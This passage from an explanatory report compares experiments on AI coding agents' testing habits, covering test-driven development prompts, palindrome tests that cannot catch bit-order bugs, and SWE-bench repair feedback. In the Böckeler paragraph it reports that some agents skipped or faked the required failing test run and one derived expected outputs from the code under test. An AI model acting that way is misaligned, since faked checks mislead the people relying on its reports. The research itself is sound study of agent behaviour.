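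Telling agents to use test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a failing test before each piece of code, changed their behaviour more clearly. They wrote twice as many tests, and in 67 of 160 attempts they had a failing test before writing much of the program, which never happened without testing instructions. Yet the programs were correct less often than with the default prompt.

Many tests used an input that could not reveal the mistake. A common error was to process a sequence of bits in the wrong order, and some agents tested this with a palindrome, which is the same in both directions. Others tested code that handles four data streams by giving it four identical streams. Adding more tests like these doesn't help, for the same reason that adding orders of 40 and 60 to T1 doesn't help find the bug in `discount`.

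Luu's own short skill scored highest. Agents using it were supposed to think of likely mistakes before writing the program and, for each one, to "come up with a check where the results differ", which is a discriminating test. Part of its lead is probably luck, since it was the best of 30 conditions, and the agents followed it only partly. One agent identified the order of the bits as a risk but tested it with a palindrome, which is the same in either order and so can't reveal the mistake.

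In *TDD inside the agent loop*, Birgitta Böckeler (2026) also found no clear benefit from test-driven development in a much smaller comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6. On one task, the test suites of two programs written without it had mutation scores of 84% and 90%, while those of four programs written with it scored between 77% and 90%. Test-driven development used roughly three to eight times as many tokens, although many of these were cheap repeated reads of the same text. Some agents skipped or faked the test run that should fail before the code is written, and one used the code under test to compute the expected output.

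These results don't contradict the advice to see a test fail before fixing a bug. In a new program, almost any test fails at first, so the failure is less informative than it is in a repair.

### Why repairs changed so little

Many agents already had a correct patch. About two thirds of the patches in Xu and Wu's baseline runs passed the official tests. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code and Codex finished 54% to 66% of their attempts with a single edit, so test results led to no further changes in those attempts. Newer models already repair nearly all of the vetted SWE-bench issues, which leaves even less room for improvement. An experiment on bugs that the agent usually fails to repair would be more likely to show a benefit.

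Some agents ignore what they are told about testing. In Luu's comparison, agents opened one of the testing skills in only 108 of 160 attempts. But ignored instructions can't explain Xu and Wu's main finding, because agents that received the replay result improved their checks.

A lack of skill fits more of the evidence. The agents that tested with palindromes looked for a mistake in a likely place but did not find an input that would reveal it. In TEX, agents learned that their patches failed other agents' tests, yet as a group they repaired no more of the bugs. Some of those tests may have been wrong, though, and an agent might break a correct patch to pass a wrong test, which would cancel some of the gains.

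The official tests may also miss improvements. Stronger tests rejected 15% to 20% of patches that had passed the official SWE-bench tests, as the previous section described. If feedback helped an agent correct one of those patches, the agent's official score would not change. Half of the tasks in Xu and Wu's trial are vetted SWE-bench issues, for which stronger tests now exist. Running the patches for those tasks on the stronger tests would show whether feedback led to improvements that the official tests missed.

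In a more direct experiment, researchers could take agents that have written wrong patches, give some a valid test that fails on their patch and others a test that passes on it, and count how many in each group correct the mistake. This would measure how well agents use a good test, separately from how well they write one.
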